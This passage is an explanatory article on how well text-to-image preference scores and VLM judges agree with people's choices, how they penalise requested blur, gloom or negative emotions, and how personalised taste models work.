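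A further stage trained the model on images without human labels to spread out its scores for images from the same prompt, particularly for stronger generators and later in a generator's training. Spreading out the scores doesn't ensure that the images are ranked correctly, since doubling every score would widen the gaps without changing the order. The researchers therefore alternated this with training on the labelled aesthetic pairs.

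In this stage, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 86.7% on HPDv3 and from 79.8% to 88.1% on prompt matching. The second gain is surprising because none of the labels in this stage were about prompt matching. The model also gained a component meant to infer from an image how capable the image's generator is. When the researchers first trained this component to recognise generators and then held its weights fixed, accuracy on HPDv3 reached only 77.8%. The component worked best when it started from random values and could learn anything that reduced the loss, so it may be detecting something other than capability.

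HPSv3++ also takes into account how far the generator's training has progressed. The same image and prompt can therefore get different scores at different stages of training, which makes HPSv3++ harder to use as a fixed standard.

Arena's reward model, which Ban and colleagues described in 2026, has a simpler design but far more data. It learned from about 5 million votes, almost nine times as many as PickScore did. People cast these votes between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. Before training, the team removed votes from careless voters and votes on poor prompts. The model is Qwen3.6-27B, a VLM, with one added layer that turns its internal state after the prompt and image into a score. The team trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss in one pass through the votes.

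During training, the program randomly made slight changes to the brightness, contrast and colours of every image and added faint noise. This was meant to keep the score from depending on such small differences, which a generator could otherwise learn to exploit.

According to Ban and colleagues, preference scores largely fail to reflect requirements specific to one prompt, such as including every object the user asked for, even after training on millions of votes. A vote records only which image the user chose. If a user asks for twenty things and chooses an image that lacks one of them, the vote doesn't record the omission, and training raises the image's score as if nothing were missing.

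## How often do the scores agree with people?

Researchers check a score against people's preferences in two ways. They can take pairs of images and count how often the higher-scoring image is the one a person picked. They can also rank generators by average score and compare that ranking with people's. A score that is often wrong about single pairs can still rank generators well if its errors cancel out over many images.

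### PickScore against human annotators

Kirstain and colleagues tested PickScore on the 500 choices they had set aside. Because users could declare a tie, the team adapted pairwise accuracy. A metric gets one point if its result matches the user's answer, half a point if only one of the two is a tie, and nothing if it picks the wrong image. Its result counts as a tie when its predicted probabilities for the two images differ by less than a threshold, which the team chose for each metric on the validation set.

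| Who or what predicts the user's choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.5% |
| Human annotators | 68.0% |
| HPS | 66.7% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% |
| CLIP (ViT-H/14) | 60.8% |
| Aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt | 56.8% |
| Chance | 56.8% |

Chance is above 50% because a metric that always declares a tie gets half a point for every clear choice and a full point for every real tie. If about 14% of the choices were ties, it would score 56.8%.

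Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, but this only means that it predicted users' choices better than outsiders did. The annotators had not written the prompts and didn't know what the images were for. PickScore had no information about the images' purpose either, but it had been trained on more than half a million choices from the same website. Nobody showed the users their own pairs a second time, so we don't know how consistent their choices were or how accurately any score could predict them.

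PickScore's lead over the annotators is uncertain because it amounts to 12 or 13 of the 500 examples, and each figure has a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points. Its lead of almost 10 points over CLIP is much more certain.

### Whose choices the test uses

A preference model tends to do best on choices collected in the same way as its training data. Ma and colleagues compared several scores on four test sets:

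| Score | Pick-a-Pic test | HPD v2 test | ImageReward test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.5% | 79.8% | 61.6% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.7% | 65.3% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% | 74.0% | 65.1% | 58.6% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 56.8% | 76.8% | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| CLIP (ViT-H/14) | 60.8% | 65.1% | 57.1% | 48.6% |

PickScore beats HPSv2 by almost 7 points on Pick-a-Pic and loses to it by 3.5 points on HPD v2. The two models have nearly the same design, so most of this difference probably comes from whose choices each was trained on.

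The aesthetic predictor gets 76.8% on HPD v2 without using the prompt, which is more than ImageReward gets with it. This makes sense because HPD v2's raters were told to prioritize looks over the match to the prompt. For the same reason, 83% accuracy on HPD v2 is weak evidence that a score measures whether an image shows what the user asked for.

### Newer images and harder pairs

All the images in the Pick-a-Pic test come from generators of 2022 and 2023. For a more recent test, *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 pairs from generators such as GPT-image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. To remove easy pairs, they had nine VLMs judge every pair twice, once in each order, and dropped a pair if at least 90% of the 18 judgments agreed. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. The team dropped pairs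 on which the annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference, which left about half.

| Score or judge | Accuracy on image generation |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | 54.7% |
| VQAScore | 58.3% |
| PickScore | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement, and the margin of error is about 3 points. CLIPScore is therefore indistinguishable from guessing, and HPSv3 is not clearly better than PickScore. The strongest VLM judges score well above both, although nobody trained them specifically to predict which image people like.

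Later tests gave similar figures. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports 75.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.4% for the same model, 70.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 67.5% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5 did in Hu and colleagues' test, so a newer VLM isn't always a better judge, though the two teams may also have worded their instructions differently.

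Annotators agreed with each other on 95.3% of the final pairs, far above the 75%, partly because the team had kept only pairs on which annotators mostly agreed. On Pick-a-Pic, without that selection, people matched the user's choice only 68% of the time. The VLMs would probably score higher on ordinary pairs, since the filter removed the pairs that VLMs could judge easily.

Hu and colleagues suggest that preference models do badly here because they learned from older images. Results from Kan and colleagues support this. On GenAI-Bench, a set of about 1,700 pairs from 2024, PickScore scored 70.0% and HPSv3 70.9%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 65.8% and GPT-5.4 at 64.2%. The order is reversed on *Multimodal RewardBench 2*. The filter can't easily explain the reversal, because it should have hurt the VLMs most.

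Kan and colleagues also noticed wrong labels and mismatched images in GenAI-Bench. They had three experts judge the pairs again and kept only those on which all three agreed with the original label. On the remaining pairs, PickScore's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 79.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 73.9% to 84.8%. Only the set of pairs had changed, so an accuracy figure means little unless we know how the testers chose them.

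Agreement also depends on whether both images come from the same generator. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from two different generators, but on only 70.4% of pairs from one generator. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%. Two images from one generator usually have similar strengths and faults, so it is harder to judge which is better. Someone choosing the best of a hundred images from one generator has to make these harder comparisons.

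Accuracy also varies with the prompts. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) shows that judges were least accurate on prompts from WISE, a benchmark that requires knowledge of the world, where their accuracy ranged from 47% to 66%. A judge may have to work out what the image should show before checking whether it does.

### Comparing two images or scoring each one

The VLM judges in these tests mostly received both images at once, while CLIPScore and PickScore rate each image alone. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) explains that single scores assume a preference depends only on the quality of each image, not on how the two interact. A judge that compares images doesn't need this assumption, but it can't rate an image on its own. Developers often want single scores because they are easy to average over prompts and to use in training.

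VLMs agree with people less often when they score images one at a time than when they compare them. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B got 59.4% on *Multimodal RewardBench 2* by comparing images and only 26.5% by scoring them individually. Random guessing would get about 50%, so many pairs probably received equal scores that were counted as errors. With a learned list of criteria, the result for individual scoring rose to about 62%. *VIEScore2* (2026) obtained 56.6% from the same VLM with individual scoring, so the result depends heavily on how the score is extracted. In that test, even GPT-5.6-terra reached only 61.4%.

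Written criteria help judges that compare images as well. Kan and colleagues trained a VLM to write a rubric for each prompt, with weights that add up to 1, and then to grade both images on every criterion from 0 to 4. For "a bicycle leaning on a red door", the result might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bicycle leans on a door | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| The door is red | 0.3 | 4 | 0 |
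| The image looks good | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| Weighted score | | 3.4 | 2.8 |

Image A wins because the colour of the door has more weight than its looks. The trained model reached 72.0%, up from about 66% for the VLM it started from. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* did not train the judge. A VLM explained why the preferred image had won in labelled pairs, and a language model merged the explanations that passed a check into one rubric. With this rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 75.1% to 78.9%.

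Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson point out in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* that earlier work reveals little about how VLM judges use qualities such as style and composition. A rubric at least states the criteria, but Kan and colleagues warn that those criteria may not be what caused the verdict.

### Different prompts, different winners

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistakes a score makes. Kasaei and colleagues compared 12 metrics with people's ratings of how well 2,400 images matched their prompts. They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

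| What the prompts test | Best metric | CLIP | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | DA Score, 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Shape | ImageReward, 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Texture | ImageReward, 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Position, left or right, above or below | VQAScore, 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Position in depth | DSG, 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Other relations, such as holding | HPS, 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Number | TIFA, 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
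| Several of these at once | VQAScore, 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

No metric agrees best with people in every category, and some of the leads are too small to mean much. For position in depth, for instance, DSG is only 0.01 ahead of HPS. DA Score, another question-based metric, uses questions about each object and its properties.

PickScore's correlation is lower than CLIP's in seven of the eight rows, although PickScore predicts people's choices much better. The raters here judged only how well the image matched the prompt, while Pick-a-Pic's users clicked the image they preferred. Learning to predict those clicks may have made PickScore slightly worse at judging the match. The images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 and methods built on them, so the correlations could be quite different for 2026 generators.

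*MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested scores and VLM judges separately for prompt match, safety, visual flaws and bias. On prompt match, HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2, picked the right image 70.1% of the time when it didn't declare a tie. Google's Gemini Ultra got 69.0%, PickScore 64.6% and GPT-4o 62.5%. So in 2024 a small preference model could still do about as well as the best VLMs.

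Given pairs of one safe and one unsafe image, PickScore picked the safe image only 42.2% of the time and HPSv2.1 41.3%, both worse than guessing. For some of the pairs, the researchers made the safe version by painting over sexual content in the unsafe one. GPT-4o was right every time it gave a clear verdict, but it declared so many ties that its accuracy fell to 35.3% when ties counted as errors.

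*MJ-Bench* also shows that a VLM's judgment can depend on image order and the rating scale. InternVL, an open VLM, chose the better match 75.8% of the time when that image came first and 34.8% when it came second. Its average over both orders was 55%, only slightly better than guessing. When it graded images instead, its accuracy was 75.8% on a scale from 0 to 10 but 27.6% on a scale from 0 to 5. To account for order effects, Hu and colleagues later presented every pair in both orders, so a judge that always chose the first image would score exactly 50%.

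### Images with more detail than the prompt

At the ICCV conference in 2025, Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, described a more specific error. They argue that CLIP, and preference models built on CLIP or BLIP, give richly detailed images scores that are too low. Their explanation treats CLIP's cosine as a measure of shared information:

cosine ≈ information shared by image and prompt / √(information in prompt × information in image)

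Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain image contains 5 units, including 3 from the prompt, so the formula gives 3 / √(4 × 5) = 0.67. A detailed image contains 16 units, including all 4 from the prompt, but scores only 4 / √(4 × 16) = 0.50. The detailed image scores lower, even though it shows everything the user asked for, because it also shows other things.

This is more of an analogy than a derivation. CLIP's image encoder may ignore details that captions rarely mention, in which case they would not lower the cosine. Tests partly support the analogy. Ba and colleagues had a language model expand simple prompts, then generated images from both versions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. The average CLIP score fell from 0.340 for the simple prompts to 0.326 for the expanded prompts, while the aesthetic score rose. PickScore also fell, but only from 22.03 to 22.01. Under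 PickScore's formula, a difference that small gives the image from the simple prompt about a 50.5% chance of being preferred.

In a larger test, the researchers compared detailed images made from expanded prompts with images that Pick-a-Pic's users had preferred. They counted the detailed image, which also came from a newer generator, as better without asking people to compare the two. CLIP scored the detailed image higher 52.8% of the time, ImageReward 58.0%, HPSv2 71.6% and PickScore 75.4%. Learning from people's choices seems to remove much of CLIP's bias against detail. Some of PickScore's supposed errors may be cases in which people would have chosen the plainer image, as the shop owner would for her stencil.

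### From pairs to generators

The figures are much higher when the task is to rank generators. Kirstain and colleagues made images for 100 COCO captions with three generators, each at guidance scales of 3, 6 and 9. People ranked the nine images for each caption, and the researchers calculated how often each of the nine settings beat the others. They did the same with PickScore and FID. PickScore's win rates had a correlation of 0.917 with people's, and FID's had a correlation of −0.900.

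FID therefore ranked the settings in almost the reverse of people's order. This is surprising because FID ignores the prompt, so one would expect its scores to be unrelated to people's choices. Kirstain and colleagues suspect the guidance scale is the cause, because people usually like the vivid images that a higher scale produces, but those images look less like the COCO photographs.

If that is right, PickScore's 0.917 is less impressive than it seems. When guidance explains most of the difference between nine settings, any score that gives vivid images higher values will rank the settings well.

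A broader test used about 14,000 choices that users had made on Pick-a-Pic's test prompts, covering 45 combinations of generator and guidance scale. The researchers computed Elo ratings for these combinations from the users' choices, and again from each metric's predictions. Averaged over 50 random orders of the comparisons, the correlation with the users' ratings was 0.790 for PickScore, 0.670 for HPS, 0.492 for ImageReward and 0.313 for CLIP. PickScore again had the advantage of being tested on choices from the same website as its training data.

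Ma and colleagues ran a similar comparison with newer generators and found Spearman correlations of 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.30 for CLIP. The aesthetic predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, reached 0.76. The generators ranged from Stable Diffusion 2 to FLUX-dev, which differ obviously in quality. Good generators were harder to tell apart. HPSv2 gave identical scores to FLUX-dev and two close rivals.

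### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose people prefer generator A to generator B on 55% of prompts, and a metric picks the wrong image on 40% of pairs, at random. The metric will show A winning when people prefer A and it is right, or when people prefer B and it is wrong:

0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.51

The 5-point lead in human votes has shrunk to 1 point. With n prompts, the usual 95% margin of error around an even result is about 0.98 / √n. Reducing that margin to 1 point (0.01) takes about 9,600 prompts, compared with about 380 for 5 points (0.05).

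| Source of the verdicts | Share of wins shown for A | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | about 380 |
| Metric with 25% random errors | 52.5% | about 1,500 |
| Metric with 40% random errors | 51% | about 9,600 |

These are minimum numbers. With 9,600 prompts, the test would still miss A's lead about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly twice as many. Automatic scoring takes little enough compute to make this feasible, so a metric that is right on only 60% of pairs can still rank generators.

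The calculation fails if the errors are not random. Suppose the metric overrates evening sun, and generator B adds evening sun more often. The metric might then be wrong on 45% of the pairs where people prefer A, but on only 35% of those where they prefer B. It is still wrong on about 40% of pairs overall, but it now shows A winning

0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.35 = 0.46

of the time. With 9,600 prompts the margin of error is 1 point, so the researchers would be confident that B is better, and they would be wrong. More prompts would only make them more confident. Pairwise accuracy can't reveal the problem, because it is practically the same for both metrics.

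VLM judges do seem to make consistent errors, mostly repeating the same mistake when asked again, though different judges may make different errors. Hu and colleagues asked each judge about the same pair up to nine times and took the majority verdict. If a judge had an independent 70% chance of being right each time, a majority of nine would be right about 90% of the time. But the largest gain they found was for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 71.3% to 72.5%, averaged over image generation and the benchmark's three other tasks.

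### Scores used in training

When a generator is trained on a score, the score's errors consistently favour that generator. Training can raise the score both by improving the images and by adding features that the score overrates, and the score doesn't measure how much of the increase comes from each.

Ba and colleagues trained one copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on PickScore and another on their own score. The copy trained on PickScore had the higher average PickScore, 22.72 against 22.15. That lead would normally predict a win in about 64% of comparisons. But when ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts, they preferred the other copy 71.4% of the time. The researchers were testing their own method, so a study by an outside team would be more convincing, but PickScore was clearly a poor measure of the generator trained on it.

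Switching to another score helps only if that score has different faults. PickScore and HPSv2 were both fine-tuned from CLIP on people's choices between images from the same period, so an image feature that distorts one score may well distort the other. Collecting new human votes on the new images is safer.

### The Arena leaderboard

Arena collects such votes continuously. A visitor types a prompt, and the site sends it to two generators and shows both images. The visitor votes for the better image or says that neither is better. The site hides the generators' names until after the vote so that a company's reputation doesn't influence it.

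The leaderboard turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which lets it rank generators that have rarely been compared directly. Suppose A beats B in 60% of their comparisons and B beats C in 60% of theirs. The model multiplies the two odds of 1.5 to 1, so A's odds of beating C are 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance. If actual votes between A and C come out differently, perhaps because C is unusually good at the things A does badly, the ratings are a compromise that fits none of the three results exactly.

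Small differences in rating take many votes to detect. A generator rated 10 points above another would be expected to win 51.4% of their comparisons, and it would take about 4,600 direct votes to tell that from a tie. Votes against other generators also help, but generators next to each other in the ranking are often too close to separate.

As a test of what users want, the leaderboard has an advantage over every benchmark with hired annotators, because its voters wrote the prompts. Its prompts are also more demanding. When Ban and colleagues tested their training method on 791 prompts from *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, the gains were smaller than on Arena's prompts, probably because the benchmark's prompts are simpler.

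Each vote takes a person's time, so developers can't use the Arena leaderboard to check hundreds of versions of a generator during training. The prompts and voters also change from month to month, so researchers can't repeat the test under the same conditions. Arena also doesn't record why people voted as they did. If the shop owner picks the bare outline, the generator that drew it gets one win, but if most other people who ask for a bicycle pick the one in evening sun, the generator that adds evening sun will end up with the higher rating.

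## What happens when a user's wishes differ from average taste?

PickScore often chooses prettier images than CLIP does, sometimes "at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt", as Kirstain and colleagues noticed. Many users probably don't mind, since they want a pretty picture. But the prettier image is wrong for a user who asks for a blurred photograph, a gloomy street or clashing colours. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how preference models score such images, and argued that following the user's instructions should take priority over general taste.

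### Prompts that ask for blur and gloom

The test started from 300 COCO captions. Guo and colleagues took descriptions of what counts as bad for 12 qualities, such as lighting, colour and detail, from the guidelines for *VisionReward*'s raters. For each caption, they drew two to four of these descriptions at random and had a large VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, work them into the caption. For example, *a bicycle leaning on a red door* might become *a bicycle leaning on a red door in murky light, badly out of focus*. *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, a web page for an earlier version of the work, shows some of the real prompts. One asks for giraffes so blurred and fragmented that nobody could recognise them, and another for a dark picture of a train with warped wheels and melted rails.

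Ten generators each made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. Each metric then scored both images against the rewritten prompt, and the correct result was a higher score for the image that fit the prompt better. This was usually the blurred or gloomy image, but some generators ignored the request.

The researchers used Qwen3-VL-235B again to judge which image fit better, and left out the pairs it rated as ties. Cohen's kappa between its judgments and people's was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The version of kappa they used counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The model's judgments are therefore fairly reliable, although it would have been better to use different VLMs to write the prompts and judge the images.

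| Score | Accuracy | Whose choices it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% | Nobody's |
| CLIP | 91.3% | Nobody's |
| PickScore | 85.1% | Website users, for their own prompts |
| HPS | 83.5% | Discord users, for their own prompts |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | Paid raters |
| MPS | 70.6% | Annotators |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | Paid raters |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | Mostly paid raters |

GPT-5-Chat, which the researchers added for comparison, made the same choice as Qwen on 85.3% of the pairs. PickScore therefore did about as well as a strong VLM. HPSv3 usually gave the higher score to the image that did not match the prompt. In one example, it gave 11.56 to the ordinary picture and 0.17 to the dark, noisy one that the prompt described.

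Other statistics from the same test imply that the blurred or gloomy image was the right answer in about nine pairs out of ten, so a program that always chose the uglier image would have been about as accurate as CLIP. A measure called AUROC allows for this imbalance. It is the chance that a score favours the requested image more strongly in a pair where that image fits better than in a pair where the ordinary image fits better, and guessing gives 50%. BLIP reached 88.8%, CLIP 81.0%, PickScore 71.3%, HPSv2.1 53.4% and HPSv3 38.5%. These figures depend on the small number of pairs in which the ordinary image was right, but they rank the scores in much the same order as the accuracies do.

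### What the untrained models could already do

ImageReward started from BLIP, and PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS started from CLIP. If the prompts had been too complicated, CLIP and BLIP should have failed as well. Guo and colleagues conclude that the preference training caused the failures.

The evidence is strongest for ImageReward, because the test includes the same kind of model with and without preference training. It is less direct for HPSv3, because the researchers did not test its starting model, Qwen2-VL-7B. The task also suited CLIP, because an encoder that ignores word order can still connect "blurred" and "dark" with a blurred, dark picture. CLIP's 91.3% therefore doesn't mean it understood the whole prompt.

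The right-hand column of the table suggests that the kind of preference data also matters. PickScore and HPS, which did best among the preference models, learned from people choosing images for their own prompts. Someone who asks for a gloomy street and gets one will often choose it. HPD v2's paid raters had to put appearance above faithfulness to the prompt. This difference in data is the most likely reason for the gap of nearly 29 points between PickScore and HPSv2.1, whose designs are almost the same. But the comparison covers only a few models, and they also differ in other ways.

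### Angry faces

A preference model might give a blurred image a low score because it treats the blur as a generator's mistake. Emotions allow a cleaner test, since an angry face can be as sharp and well lit as a happy one. Guo and colleagues generated pictures of happy people with Google's Nano Banana, then used it to edit each picture to make the person sad, angry or fearful while keeping everything else the same. They then checked whether each metric scored the edited face above the happy one when the prompt described the negative emotion.

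| Score | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt specified anger, HPSv3 scored the happy face higher 81% of the time. The happy pictures were the originals and the others were edits, so small editing flaws may have lowered the negative faces' scores. But the angry and sad faces were both edits, and HPSv3 did much worse on anger than on sadness, so the emotion itself must have affected the scores.

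ImageReward scored 55% on anger and BLIP scored 96%, which again shows the effect preference training can have. ImageReward's raters had to rank distressing images lower, and they may sometimes have applied that rule to angry or frightened faces. Mannering and colleagues object that this work does not identify the factor that most biases the scores of faces.

### Photographs and paintings

The tests so far used generated images, and a generator's attempt at an ugly picture may just be a bad one. The researchers therefore turned to AVA, a collection of photographs from photography sites, with labels such as motion blur and image grain. One language model searched it for deliberately unconventional photographs and a second checked the results, leaving 2,928. The second model also wrote two captions for each photograph, one describing its content and style and the other only its content. A generator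 called Z-Image Turbo made a clean picture from the content-only caption.

HPSv3 then scored the photograph and the clean picture against the caption that included the style. The clean picture scored 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, although the photograph should have won easily because the caption describes it and the clean picture lacks the style. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and for extreme exposure, and 13.2 for pictures that imitate worn or damaged film. The gap was smaller between generated images, and Guo and colleagues suggest that most generators leave some polish on an image even when the prompt asks for none.

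The test with paintings gave more striking results but is weaker evidence. About 10,000 paintings, with captions from a VLM, had an average HPSv3 score of 5.86, which would put them tenth out of twelve on the HPSv3 leaderboard of August 2025. Guo and colleagues' ICML slides give scores of 5.23 for Munch's *The Scream* and 1.73 for Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté*, while polished generated images often score between 10 and 15. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so the captions were accurate. But the leaderboard's generators were given other prompts, and preference training doesn't make scores for different prompts comparable, so a low score for *The Scream* doesn't establish that HPSv3 would rank it below another picture of the same scene. The photographs are better evidence because each one was compared with another image under the same caption.

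### Generators tuned to general taste

A developer who trains a generator on such a score may pass the same preferences on to it. To measure this, Guo and colleagues used HPSv3, which is good at recognising conventional polish. They scored two images from each generator, one ordinary and one meant to look bad, against the original caption, which mentions no flaws. A generator that follows instructions should score high on the first image and much lower on the second.

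| Generator | Ordinary image | Image with requested flaws | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-dev | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux (FLUX-dev trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP) | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| Flux Krea | 12.1 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| The same, trained on PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

DanceFlux hardly changed its output when a prompt asked for flaws. When the VLM judge compared which image better fit the rewritten prompt, it chose the one made from that prompt over the ordinary image only about 36% of the time. DanceFlux's developers had included the CLIP score in the reward to keep the model faithful to prompts, but this evidently wasn't enough.

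The version of Stable Diffusion trained on PickScore is a milder case. When prompts asked for flaws, its images were much more polished than those from the version without this training, but the VLM judged that they followed the request about as often. The small difference in success rates could be due to chance (p = 0.57). This fits PickScore's fairly good result in the earlier test.

Flux Krea was also tuned to preferences, but they were those of the small team that made it, who wanted to avoid the typical look of generated images. It followed the requests best of the Flux models, possibly because the team's taste was less conventional, or because they started from an earlier, untuned version of the model and changed it less.

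The researchers also inserted "happy", "sad", "angry" or "fearful" into 30 otherwise neutral prompts and used BLIP to score how well each resulting face showed the emotion, from 0 to 1. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happiness but only 0.27 for anger, compared with 0.50 and 0.51 for FLUX-dev and 0.60 and 0.84 for Nano Banana. DanceFlux's results suggest that the bias towards cheerfulness can come from training on a preference score. Image generators in general probably don't share this bias, since Mehta and Buntain reported in 2024 that they tend to produce negative emotions.

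### The dispute over a universal taste

Guo and colleagues accept that an average taste exists as a statistical fact, but they object to treating it as a standard for everyone. In their view, training on a preference model aligns a generator with "an imaginary, abstract person" instead of the user typing the prompt. They compare a generator to Photoshop, a tool that should carry out its user's wishes whether or not other people share them.

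They also predict a longer-term effect they call reversed alignment. A user who asks for decay or grief and gets something glossy gradually stops asking. Meanwhile, polished images fill people's feeds and come to seem normal. When developers collect the next set of preferences, people choose more of what they are used to, and the next generator becomes narrower still. The experiments test scores and generators, not how users change over time, so this prediction is untested. The starting conditions do exist, however, since HPSv3's raters were mostly young and its training data left out pairs on which they disagreed.

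Another part of the argument is based on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simple number gradually replaces a rich and subtle value. Someone who starts counting steps to get healthier may end up caring only about the count. Similarly, a developer who wants beautiful images may end up pursuing a high HPSv3 score, even when the higher-scoring images are not the more beautiful ones.

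One objection is that blur, noise and melted shapes are technical faults, not artistic choices, so a score should penalise them. Guo and colleagues accept this only for lack of clarity, and even then they point out that photographers use blur to convey motion or mood. They treat darkness, sadness and unrealistic proportions as matters of style. Their answer seems right for the emotion test and most of the photographs, but it is less convincing for some of the generated prompts, which combine several randomly chosen defects in a way that few users would.

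The other objection is that a generator needs some default, which should reasonably be one that pleases most people. Taste isn't completely personal. The *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* (2026) had ten experts judge each of 400 sets of images with similar subjects, and found much higher agreement about the best and worst images when experts ranked them directly. If a prompt doesn't specify lighting, most users will probably prefer attractive lighting to murky lighting, and the developer has no better information about what this user wants.

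That is a good reason to follow general taste where the prompt leaves something open. It doesn't justify the failures described above, because those prompts specified the blur, the darkness or the anger. A default is acceptable partly because the user can override it. If the shop owner types "a bicycle leaning on a red door" and gets a sunlit street, she can add "bare outline, flat colours, no shading" and try again. If the score still ranks the sunlit street higher, a developer who uses it to select or train on images has taken away her ability to override the default. Guo and colleagues also say that a system may reasonably prioritise general preferences by default as long as it carries out explicit requests.

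The same generator can produce conventionally beautiful images when the prompt leaves the style open and unpleasant ones when the prompt asks for them. Nano Banana's ordinary images scored about as high as FLUX-dev's, but its score fell by almost three times as much when the prompt asked for flaws. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-Image also does well at both kinds of image.

It is harder to say how many people this affects, because the test prompts came from a VLM and don't show how often real users ask for ugliness. Some users do want less polish. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, some participants enjoyed the weird, surreal look of early generators and dismissed newer ones as "corny". For them, changes that developers count as progress had made the tool worse. We can't estimate how common that view is from a handful of interviews,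 or from preference datasets that record only which image won.

### Learning one person's taste

Adding words to the prompt helps only if users know what they like and can describe it. Otherwise, a scoring model would have to learn their taste from their choices. Suppose 60% of the people who type the shop owner's prompt prefer the sunlit street and 40% prefer the bare outline. A model that gives each image a single score can predict at most 60% of the choices, by ranking the street first for everyone. Collecting more votes won't raise this limit. A model that is also given the user's identity could in principle predict every choice.

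The well-known preference models keep no lasting record of any individual's taste, as *PALATE* (2026) notes of ImageReward, MPS and the HPS series. *PALATE* presents a method for retouching portraits that draws on what people with similar taste have in common. Other researchers have built models of individual taste for image generation, which differ in how much each user has to provide.

*Personalize at Test Time*, from October 2026, uses only a record of which images a user chose. The method has three steps:

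1. A VLM labels 50,000 images with about 500 visual attributes, such as art style, colours and mood. A small network compresses these attributes into 50 dimensions.
2. Another network learns to score any image on each of the 50 dimensions. These scores are the same for all users.
3. For each user, the program finds 50 weights that best explain that user's past choices under the Bradley–Terry model. A user's score for an image is the weighted sum of its 50 dimension scores.

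As a simplified example, suppose the sunlit street scores 0.9 for detail and 0.8 for warm light, and the bare outline scores 0.1 for detail and 0.2 for warm light. The shop owner usually prefers plain drawings, so her past choices have given detail a negative weight.

| | Weight for detail | Weight for warm light | Score of street | Score of outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average user | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
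| Shop owner | −2.0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.1 |

The average user would choose the street about 75% of the time, and the shop owner would choose the outline about 79%. Only the weights differ between the two rows, not the images' dimension scores, so the program can add a new user without retraining a large model.

If a user has made only a few choices, one or two odd clicks might lead the program to give that user extreme weights. The researchers therefore split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal adjustment, and they penalize large adjustments. In the example, the shared part is (1.0, 0.5) and the shop owner's adjustment is (−3.0, 0). A user with no history would get just the shared weights.

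On the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most data, this method correctly predicted about 77.1% of the choices it had not trained on, compared with 69.5% for a version that used the same weights for everyone. The researchers grouped users by how many choices were available for training, from 11–20 up to more than 60. Personal weights improved accuracy by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points in every group, so even 11–20 choices were enough to help. Most of the users, 390 of the 631, were in the group with more than 60.

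The real gain for a new user might be smaller, because images and prompts recur in Pick-a-Pic. If the 50 test choices were selected at random from each user's record, some of them probably involved images that the user had also chosen in the examples given to the program. A test on new prompts would be more informative.

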